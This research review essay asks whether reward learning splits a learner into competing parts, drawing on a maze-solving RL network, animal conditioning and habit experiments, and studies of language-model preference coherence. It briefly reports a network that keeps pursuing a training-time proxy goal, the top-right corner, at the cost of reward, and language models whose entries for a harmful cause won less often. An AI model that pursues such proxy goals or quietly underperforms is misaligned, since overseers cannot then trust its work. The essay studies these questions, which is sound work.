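When a network has no slots, researchers have to find its parts themselves. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. (Alex Turner, of shard theory, is a co-author.) Every training maze was different, but the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so the network could earn the same reward by looking for cheese or by heading for the corner.

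The two policies lead to different places when the cheese is not in the corner. Mini and colleagues put the network in about 5,000 such mazes, each with a decision square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right about 71% of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82% of the time. The distances were from the corner to the cheese, from the decision square to the cheese along the path, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, though it shouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about the length of the walk. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, much as shard theory would predict for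 a shard.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the source of this behaviour. About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the numbers in them with the numbers the network produced in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

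They could also redirect the network by hand. When they set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single channel, to a high value, the network often went to the matching place in the maze as if the cheese were there. This didn't work everywhere, and places near the usual route to the top-right corner were easier to target than places far from it. Changing all 11 channels worked a little better than changing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

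This is the best evidence so far that ordinary reward learning can leave a network with two destinations. Nobody designed a corner-seeking part or attached a reward to the corner itself. But the behaviour doesn't require two agents, because a single evaluator that gave some value to nearby cheese and some to the corner would choose in a similar way. The formula that predicted the network's choices was also a single weighted sum of distances.

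The pull towards the corner does well on some of the four tests. Its standard is being in the corner, which differs from the training reward for cheese. The network reaches the corner in mazes it has never seen, so it doesn't depend on one memorised route. The pull also persists when it makes the network miss the cheese, at least while the network isn't learning. Further training with the cheese in other places might remove the pull, which would make it look more like an uncorrected mistake than a part that can maintain its influence.

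The case that the corner pull has varied means of its own is also weaker than it looks. When Mini and colleagues edited a cheese channel, the network went to the new target, which suggests that the same route-finding process can serve different targets. If the corner pull uses that process too, it is closer to one of Byrnes's preferences, which share a planner, than to an agent with its own planner. The edits don't settle the removal test, because they changed where the network was heading but didn't remove the corner pull while leaving everything else intact. By the same tests, the cheese channels are modules, because they supply only a location and have no goal.

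### Clusters, shared steps and changing goals

Networks trained on many tasks also show that a learner can develop specialized parts without developing separate goals. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained one recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, on 20 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to animals. The network developed groups of units that were active only in some tasks, and disabling a group mainly harmed the tasks that used it. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that such networks reuse the same patterns of activity across tasks. For instance, two tasks that both require remembering a direction can use the same mechanism to hold it in memory.

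So these networks are divided partly by the steps that tasks share, and one task may use several groups. The groups pass something like the removal test, since damaging one can leave others intact. But a mechanism for remembering a direction doesn't pursue anything, and researchers trained these networks on correct answers rather than reward.

Changing goals can divide a network more sharply. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) used simulated evolution, in which small networks mutate and the best ones reproduce. In one task, a network had to report whether a small grid had an object on the left *and* an object on the right. In some runs, the goal alternated between this and reporting whether there was an object on the left *or* on the right. The alternating goals produced networks with separate parts for the two sides, whereas a fixed goal usually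 produced networks without this separation. Both goals involved the same two subproblems, so a network with separate parts only had to change how it combined their answers.

*Selection processes for subagents* leaves open whether modularity requires goals that vary over time. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, partly answer this question. They penalized networks for their connections, and modular networks evolved even though the goal stayed the same, so variation is not the only route to modularity. These results are about evolving populations, though, and an individual learner may respond differently. In Willi and colleagues' experiments, a learned router had more trouble keeping its skills when the games changed rarely.

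Other work has found a single planner, though we might have expected a collection of habits. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of its rules. They could predict from its internal activity where the player would later step and which way the boxes would move, and they could change the agent's later actions by altering that activity.

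Boxes in Sokoban get in one another's way, so a plan for one has to account for the rest. Training should therefore favor a mechanism that coordinates all the moves, although the Sokoban agent could in principle have had a separate sub-policy for each box, each competing to push its own. Shard theory also predicts that conflicts will shrink in this situation, because the relevant parts are active together throughout training.

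### What kept the parts separate

In the systems with slots, the task reward alone did not reliably prevent collapse. Lasting or specialised sub-policies survived more reliably when something else put a single policy at a disadvantage, either a penalty on switching options, a penalty on information, or tasks with little in common. A penalty on connections had a similar effect in evolving networks. Division tended to disappear, or to stop being useful, when one policy could explore well, when the tasks shared most of their skills, or when the learning rule favoured whichever part was ahead early on. In the maze network, two standards could both survive without any penalty because they always agreed during training, so the reward never distinguished between them.

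None of these studies found a part that passes all four tests. Options, experts and clusters of units can be separate without having goals of their own. The information-buying primitives each get a share of the reward, but nobody has shown that one finds new ways to pursue its share when this harms the whole agent. The maze network's pull toward the corner comes closest. To find out whether it passes, researchers would have to test whether it can be removed without harming the pursuit of cheese, whether it has its own route-finding machinery, and how long it lasts if the network is trained further with the cheese away from the corner.

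## Evidence from animals and people

Further training might erase the maze network's pull towards the corner, or only suppress it until something brought it back. Psychologists have studied the same question in animals since Pavlov. Researchers can also briefly silence part of an animal's brain to see what the rest does without it.

### Fears that return

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock to its feet. After a few pairings it freezes whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, a procedure psychologists call extinction, and the rat stops freezing.

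The classic Rescorla-Wagner model stores one number for each cue, the strength of its link with the shock, and moves that number towards the outcome of each trial. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that a model like this treats extinction as unlearning. The number rises during training and falls during extinction, leaving no trace of the fear in the model.

Most researchers now reject this view because the fear comes back. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues (2006), in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, review four ways this happens:

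- A change of place. A rat that learned the fear in one box and lost it in another freezes again when it returns to the first box. Fear can also return in a third box where the rat has had neither training nor extinction.
- The passing of time. The rat freezes again if enough time goes by before the next tone.
- A new shock. The rat gets a shock without the tone, and afterwards it freezes at the tone. This works only if the shock comes in the box where the test takes place.
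- Retraining. Fear can return much faster than the rat first learned it.

The "place" can even be a drug. Rats that lost their fear while on tranquillisers showed it again when sober.

Fear that has been weakened by extinction also differs from fear that was never strong. Mark Bouton compared a partly extinguished signal with one that was equally weak because it had received little training. When he made the box itself frightening, fear of the extinguished signal rose and fear of the other did not. A single number for each signal can't explain this, since both numbers would have been the same. Extinction does have some lasting effect, since the fear that returns in a new place is weaker than in rats that never went through extinction.

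### How a learner could start a second set of values

David Redish and colleagues (2007) and Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv (2010) explained these results with models in which the learner also guesses which of several hidden situations it is in and keeps separate values for each. When its predictions fail badly enough, it infers a new situation and starts a new set of values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat expects a shock after 95% of tones in the old situation and after 50% in a new one, and that it initially puts the chance of being in a new one at 10%. A tone without a shock has a probability of 0.05 in the old situation and 0.5 in the new one. After one such tone, the probability of the new situation rises to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 53%. After two it is 92%, and after three it is 99%.

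*Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* describes how the learner then updates its values. It applies the Rescorla-Wagner rule within each situation, but scales the correction by the probability of that situation:

change in w_k = η · p_k · (outcome − prediction in situation k)

Here w_k is the strength of the tone's link with shock in situation k, p_k is the probability of that situation, and η is the learning rate. If w starts at 1 in the old situation and η = 0.2, a learner with only one situation would bring w down to 0.11 after ten tones without a shock. The rat in the example brings it down only to 0.89, because it soon decides that these tones don't belong to the old situation. The fear is nearly intact, and anything that makes the old situation seem likely again will bring it back.

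This is a detailed account of how reward learning could create separate sub-policies without anyone setting their number in advance. But the designer builds in the ability to infer new situations, much as Sotala's robot comes with a program that creates managers. The sub-policies also don't have to compete. A rat that freezes in one box and feeds calmly in another may have the same preferences in both but expect shocks only in the first, so its choices can still fit one utility function. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* treats the box as something that changes the learner's beliefs but has no value of its own. This agrees with a finding that Bouton and colleagues stress, that fear can return in a box that is not itself frightening.

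The hidden-situation account predicts, unexpectedly, that a few more shocks can help remove a rat's fear. If the shocks stop suddenly, the rat should infer a new situation and keep the old fear. If they gradually become rarer, no single trial is surprising enough to suggest a new situation, so the rat should revise the old values. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports a test of this. Fear stayed low after gradual extinction, both after a delay and after a new shock. It returned after ordinary extinction, and also after a schedule in which the shocks became more frequent during extinction, so the order of the shocks mattered.

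A learner with one set of values might still produce some of these effects if it could learn safety as well as danger. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds safety learning to the classic model. During extinction, the box comes to inhibit fear, and this inhibition fades with time. If the tone adds 10 units of fear and the box subtracts 9, the rat's fear is 1. If the inhibition then fades to 4, the fear rises to 6. The model implies that waiting should restore less fear if the rat is tested in a different box, where there is no inhibition to fade. When the paper came out, its authors knew of no experiment that had tested this.

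### A memory that rewards can erase

The most serious challenge to hidden situations comes from Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They taught mice that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. They then stopped the sugar after tone A, in one of three ways:

| Group | Extinction of tone A | Relearning tone A later |
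|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tone A alone, never with sugar | Within a few trials |
| 2 | Tone A without sugar, mixed with tone B, which still brought sugar half the time | As slow as the first learning, and 40% of the mice never relearned it |
| 3 | Five days of tone A alone without sugar, then days of tone B with sugar half the time | Slower than relearning tone B |

All three groups later had ordinary extinction of tone B, and all relearned B quickly. The second group's result is compatible with Redish's model. Because tone B still brought sugar, the mice would have thought they were in the old situation and changed that situation's values. But the third group went through the same five days as the first, so by then its mice should have inferred a new situation, which would have protected the old memory of tone A. Rewards that came days later, with a different tone, still damaged that memory.

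Jeong and colleagues propose that the mouse looks backwards. It stores the share of rewards that tone A preceded, P(A ← reward), and works out from this how likely tone A is to bring a reward:

P(A → reward) = P(A ← reward) · P(reward) / P(A)

Suppose the mouse hears each tone 100 times and gets 50 rewards after each. Half of the 100 rewards followed tone A, and the mouse stores this fraction as 0.5. There were as many rewards in total as A tones, so the last part of the formula, rewards per A tone, is 1, and the mouse expects a reward after half of the A tones. In ordinary extinction the rewards stop. Rewards per A tone falls to zero and the mouse stops licking, but the stored 0.5 doesn't change because there are no rewards to update it. When rewards resume, the licking quickly returns. The stored number falls only when rewards arrive without tone A, as they did in groups 2 and 3. The researchers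 also found that suppressing the activity of dopamine neurons during those rewards protected the memory.

On this account, an old response can return in a mouse that has only one stored association and an estimate of how common rewards are, so its return is not enough to show that the mouse has two sets of values. The dispute is still open. In an experiment by Qian and colleagues, extra rewards weakened the response to a cue more when no cue preceded them than when a different cue did. Qian and colleagues took this as evidence for forward-looking learning. Jeong and colleagues reply that animals partly treat two cues for the same reward as one cue, which would protect the original association.

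Whichever model is right, an extinguished fear is a poor candidate for a sub-agent. Like the fears of Sotala's robot, it persists when circumstances no longer justify it, but these experiments show only that the rat freezes again, not that it finds new ways to avoid the shock.

### Two ways through a maze

A cross-shaped maze provides a clearer case of coexisting sub-policies. Suppose a rat always starts at the south end and always finds food in the west arm. It could learn to go to the place where the food is, or it could learn to turn left. Both policies earn the same reward in training, just as going to the cheese and going to the corner did for the maze network. When the rat starts from the north, the policies lead to different arms, because a left turn now takes it to the empty east arm.

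Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats this way for 14 days, four trials a day, and tested them from the opposite start on days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each test, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that temporarily silences neurons. The injections went into the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, or into part of the caudate nucleus, which belongs to the striatum.

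| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate | Went to the place | Went to the place |

With more training, the rats switched from the place policy to the turning policy. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus left the rats with no preference, which suggests that the turning policy wasn't yet strong enough to take over. On day 16, silencing the caudate brought the place policy back, so the rats had not lost it.

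*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews many later experiments that support this division, though at least one contradicts it. In some of them, rats learned a turn faster after damage or silencing in the hippocampus, which suggests that the two systems compete even while the animal is learning. Stress shifts animals towards relying on a learned turn.

The two policies also respond differently when food loses its value, for example when experimenters pair it with an injection that makes the animal sick. Rats that navigate by place then tend to stop going to the food, while rats that rely on a learned turn tend to keep turning towards it. A rat that turns towards food it no longer wants is following a dominated strategy, because of how the turn policy stores what it learned.

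Goodman describes one experiment in which the habit was less rigid than this. After the food had made them sick, mice with long training still ran to it if they started from the usual arm, but they relied less on the old turn if they started from the opposite arm. Damage to the inner part of the striatum removed this flexibility. So the brain has some way to check whether a habit still suits the circumstances, and an unfamiliar starting point may trigger that check.

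The turning policy passes the removal test, since Packard and McGaugh switched it off and the rat still navigated. It also persists to the rat's disadvantage. But it has no standard of success of its own and only one way to act. The place policy is more flexible and serves the rat's present appetite for food. The maze experiment therefore shows two sub-policies and that the arbitration between them changes, but it doesn't show two sub-agents.

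### When approaching is the wrong move

Some conflicts are between a learned action and a built-in one. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick at twice the speed. Running towards the cup widened the gap, so a chick could eat only by running away and letting the cup catch up. The chicks kept chasing the cup and largely failed to learn to run away.

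Pigeons make a similar mistake. David and Harriet Williams reported in 1969 that pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled food, even though each peck cancelled the food.

People show a milder version of this. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, volunteers learned by trial and error whether to press a button or hold still for each of several pictures. With some pictures they could win money, and with others they could lose it. They learned to press more easily than to hold still when they could win money, and the reverse when they could lose it. The usual explanation is that the prospect of reward encourages action and the prospect of punishment discourages it, whatever the person has learned about pressing.

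The standard model for this task adds the two influences together:

score for pressing = Q(press) + b + π · V

score for holding still = Q(hold still)

Here V is the value of the situation, which is positive if a win is possible and negative if a loss is. π sets how strongly V affects action, and b is a general tendency to press. Suppose a person has learned that holding still is worth 0.6 and pressing 0.2. With b = 0.2, π = 0.5 and V = 0.5, pressing scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.65, so the person is more likely to press than to hold still. If the picture threatened a loss and V were −0.5, pressing would score 0.15.

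The bias can do lasting damage by limiting what people try. The paper suggests that someone who happens to get a reward after pressing may keep pressing and never find out that holding still works better. Similarly, the options that Liu and Jing studied settled on wrong actions because they stopped exploring. In the brain scans, the striatum tracked the value of both kinds of action, but the researchers found no difference between winning and avoiding loss in how it represented those values. They warn that this doesn't prove there was no such difference in the brain.

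The built-in tendency continues even when it keeps the animal from its food, so it passes the test of persistence. But it is even less flexible than the rat's turn. If the chick's approach system pursued food by varied means, the chick would have tried running the other way, found that it worked and kept doing it.

### A teaching signal that ignores reward

Habits like the rat's turn might come from ordinary reward learning that stops checking its results, or the brain might have a separate way to learn them. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second explanation in the tail of the striatum, where other researchers had found dopamine responses to threats.

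The mice heard a burst of tones and had to choose the left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, but hardly responded to the reward. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned, then grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the mice were making the same movement. A larger or smaller reward than usual made no significant difference.

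This is what one would expect from an action prediction error, the gap between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. Learning from this error strengthens whatever action the animal takes, whether or not it is rewarded. Suppose a mouse's habit gives a 50% chance of turning left after a low tone. If the mouse turns left, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the chance rises to 55%. Once the chance reaches 90%, another left turn produces an error of only 0.1.

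Greenstreet and colleagues also stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while mice were making a choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. The signal appears to promote repetition without being pleasant or unpleasant.

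A system that only copies past actions can't find the reward. A mouse that relied on it alone and began by choosing at random would learn to keep choosing at random. In the researchers' computer model, a second system therefore learns from reward and guides most early choices, while the habit system copies those choices and speeds up learning. In the mice, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and the effect began to grow once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

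Control therefore moved to the habit, as it did in Packard and McGaugh's rats. Those rats went back to navigating by place when the caudate was silenced, but when Greenstreet and colleagues silenced the tail in expert mice, performance got worse and no other policy fully took over. Their model reproduces this by having the reward-trained action policy fade once rewards are no longer surprising. Old sub-policies may therefore not always survive under new ones.

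The results also complicate the case for a separate threat system in the same region. Greenstreet and colleagues found responses to threat in the same place, in the same mice. They suggest that two genetically different groups of dopamine neurons may carry signals about danger and repetition to the tail. If so, researchers will have to separate the two signals before deciding which one drives a given act of avoidance.

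### Many signals, one system

Dopamine signals can also vary widely without training separate parts. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. A signal about something other than reward may simply improve the animal's model of the world, which the animal can use for all its goals.

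Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, encountered the problem in recordings from mice running down a virtual corridor. The mice saw towers on both sides and had to turn at the end towards the side with more. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Daw at first advised the collaborator who had made the recordings to fit them to the standard model, in which dopamine signals a single error in predicting reward. But as the mice ran down the corridor, different neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position or a tower on one side. At the end, most of the neurons responded similarly to the reward.

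A model that grew out of this work keeps a single reward and splits the error among the features the animal uses to predict it. For N features, neuron i reports

δ_i = r/N + w_i · (γ · φ_i′ − φ_i)

Here r is the reward, φ_i and φ_i′ are the strength of feature i before and after the latest step, w_i is how much that feature contributes to predicted reward, and γ is the discount factor. The neurons' errors sum to exactly the error of an ordinary monolithic learner. If one neuron's error is 0.5 and another's is −0.2, the total is 0.3, and only that total affects learning when the signals mix.

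The recordings, from 303 neurons in 20 mice, support this reading. Neurons that responded to towers on one side responded much more strongly when that side already had more towers, a situation in which the mouse was more likely to choose correctly. Their activity therefore reflected something about expected reward as well as the sight of a tower.

The model also suggests how to tell whether many signals serve one system. If they do, they should all respond when reward arrives, because every neuron gets a share of the reward, r. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum hardly responds to reward, so it fits the model poorly and looks more like a separate teaching signal.

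### Sooner or later

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about people. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller amounts of money sooner and larger amounts later. Some brain areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was available the same day. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active for all choices. The researchers concluded that an impatient system, which responds mainly to immediate reward, competes with a patient one.

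Suppose the patient system values $20 at 20 and $30 two weeks later at 29, while the impatient system adds 15 to anything available today. The person takes $20 today, since 35 is more than 29. If both payments are delayed by four weeks, the impatient system adds nothing and the person prefers the $30.

A single system can produce the same reversal if it values a reward of size A after D days at A / (1 + kD). With k = 0.1, $20 today is worth 20, and $30 in 14 days is worth 12.5. If both rewards are delayed by another four weeks, they are worth about 5.3 and 5.8, so the order changes. So we can't infer the number of systems from the reversal alone.

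In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher offered people a choice between $20 immediately and a larger amount up to six months later. They used each person's choices to estimate how much the delayed reward was worth to that person, then looked for brain activity that tracked this value. They found it in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, which McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system. If these regions formed an impatient system, their activity should have reflected a lower value for delayed rewards than people's choices did. Instead, the activity matched the choices, which suggests that the brain values immediate and delayed rewards in the same way.

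In 2010, Kable and Glimcher reported that people were just as impatient when the earlier reward was 60 days away as when it was immediate. Both the two-system formula and the single curve predict more patience when the earlier reward is delayed. People seemed to measure delay from the soonest reward on offer, and activity in the same brain areas again tracked the value of the options.

The lateral prefrontal cortex, by contrast, seems to help turn values into choices. Also in 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt it on the left side. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. If the region evaluated rewards in a way that favored later ones, disrupting it should have changed the ratings too. The prelimbic cortex seemed to play a similar role in rats that faced both food and the threat of shock.

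Even a single valuation system can make a person incoherent. With the curve above, someone offered $20 in 28 days or $30 in 42 days will choose the $30, but on day 28 they would pay $1 to switch to the $20. This strategy is dominated, because they end up with $19 on day 28 when choosing the $20 at the start would have given them $20 that same day. The curve also equals the average of many evaluators, each discounting at its own constant rate, so we can again describe the person as either one evaluator or many.

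### What an animal is born with

Much of the division in these experiments exists before the animal learns anything. Goodman describes studies in sharks, goldfish and turtles where damage to a region thought to correspond to the hippocampus impaired learning about places but not learning to make a particular turn, so the separation may have evolved very long ago. Chicks approach food they can see without having to learn to, and if different kinds of dopamine neuron carry the signals about threat and movement, genes probably help set up the separate channels. Shard theory assumes that the cortex starts out nearly blank, but many of these differences lie in older parts of the brain.

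Learning still determines what each part does and how much control it gets. Packard and McGaugh's rats had a hippocampus and a caudate from birth, but the turn came to control their choices only after many days of practice. An artificial network with no such regions would be a better test of whether learning alone divides a learner into parts. Jeong and colleagues simulated their task with a recurrent network that learns to predict reward and has no built-in ability to infer hidden situations. The mice had relearned tone A faster after ordinary extinction than after extinction mixed with rewarded trials of tone B, but the network did not.

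## Evidence from language models

Language models are an imperfect test of whether reinforcement learning alone can divide a learner into competing sub-agents. They have no inherited brain regions for danger or navigation, but reward is only part of their training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to encourage answers that people rate highly or that pass a program's checks. The novels and arguments in the original collection contain characters with conflicting aims, and a model can learn to write like any of them before it gets its first reward.

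If a finished model seems divided, we can't assume that reward training caused the division. Comparing the model before and after reward training would help, but most experiments on whether a model's choices fit one utility function use finished models.

### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models from 2023 and 2024 to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and the model could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and counted the answers. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the formula

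P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if a kayak has an average utility of 1.0 and a parrot has 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 73% of the time.

If one set of utilities also predicts choices the researchers left out of the fit, a single ranking describes the model's answers well. The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Preference cycles also became rarer, with a probability below 1% in the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

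The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity with a linear formula. We would expect this if the network computed a single score for each outcome, but a score that researchers can read out may not drive the model's behaviour.

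Forced choices can't reveal incomplete preferences like a veto committee's, because the model must always name one option. Its answers might split evenly whether it values the options equally or doesn't rank them at all.

### When the question changes

Some models chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, because averaging the answers over both orders of the outcomes gives an even split and makes the utilities fit better. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors to them or placed them after long passages about software.

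Changing the permitted answers had a larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that, in a test on 11 countries, GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. The forced choice might therefore have produced the ranking. Or the model might have a slight bias and also have learned that equality is the proper answer when a neutral option is available.

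Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 from 2025 and GPT-5.4 mini from 2026. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

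Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. An instruction stressing the importance of good work raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models could do better. The stakes could also matter, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So the ranking predicts how a model answers questions about outcomes, but it did not act as a goal that the model worked towards.

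*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to GPT-5.4 (2026). Each model had to begin the task it chose, so its choices had consequences. When the tasks were answering questions from the public, more capable models again had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that most strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 less biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

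Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a model that chooses by an option's position is inconsistent whatever the reason. Always taking the first option does no harm if the model is indifferent, but if the habit overrides a real preference, the model can end up with something it likes less.

### Improving one of the options

An agent that chooses A over B should not start choosing B when A gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 series of seven statements, each ordered from the least to the most desirable version of an outcome. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passed the test for a series and a comparison statement if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% would fail because of the drop from 50% to 48%.

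The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, but when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. A model could therefore recognise an improvement and still choose the improved version less often against a different outcome. A gap in the model's preferences wouldn't explain this, because an agent with such a gap has no reason to choose an option less often after it improves.

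However, the test is strict. If each of the six steps independently went the right way 92% of the time, only 61% of the series would pass. The win rates also closely followed a rising curve, so most choices moved in the right direction.

Pass rates did not rise steadily with size. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped, but not always:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
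|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GLM-4.5 dates from 2025, and the GPT-5.4 models and Opus 4.6 date from 2026. Among the models that reasoned, the average pass rate was 89% for statements about life and species, but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements among the people who wrote their training text. If so, some of the inconsistency could come from text prediction rather than from reward.

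*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tests models against six standard conditions for rational choice, reports that the order of a model's preferences is steadier than their strength. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' estimates of what another person would pay. If a model estimates that someone would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $15 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford and colleagues found that a single utility function could not faithfully summarise such answers. This is evidence about how models judge other people's preferences, and the models' own preferences may be more consistent.

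### Steady errors and variable errors

Even a model with consistent preferences may act inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value near 1 means nearly all its error comes from inconsistency.

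In one of the versions they used, an answer is a list of probabilities, and the error is its squared distance from the correct list. Suppose a question has two options, A is correct, and the model always answers with complete confidence. If it is wrong a fraction q of the time, bias² is 2q² and variance is 2q(1 − q), so the error is 2q and the error-incoherence is 1 − q.

| How often the model is wrong | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
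|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 40% of the time | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 10% of the time | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

A model can become more accurate and more "incoherent" at the same time, because the measure describes the mix of its remaining errors, not their number.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

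Larger models did not consistently do better on this measure. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

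Allowing more reasoning slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several independent answers lowered it more, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. For the model in the table that is wrong 40% of the time, averaging four answers cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. However, an agent can't use averaging to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

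Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear correct answers, and they warn that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The measure also doesn't count sub-agents. Two sub-agents that took control at random would add variance, but so would a single policy that chose its actions at random. A sub-agent that always took over in a particular situation would add bias.

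### How both results can be right

*Utility Engineering* concerns what a model prefers on average, while *The Hot Mess of AI* concerns how much its results vary, so a model can be coherent in one sense and not the other. For example, a model can always prefer working code to broken code and still write a different bug each time. It could also have cyclic preferences but make the same mistake every time, which would give it an error-incoherence of 0.

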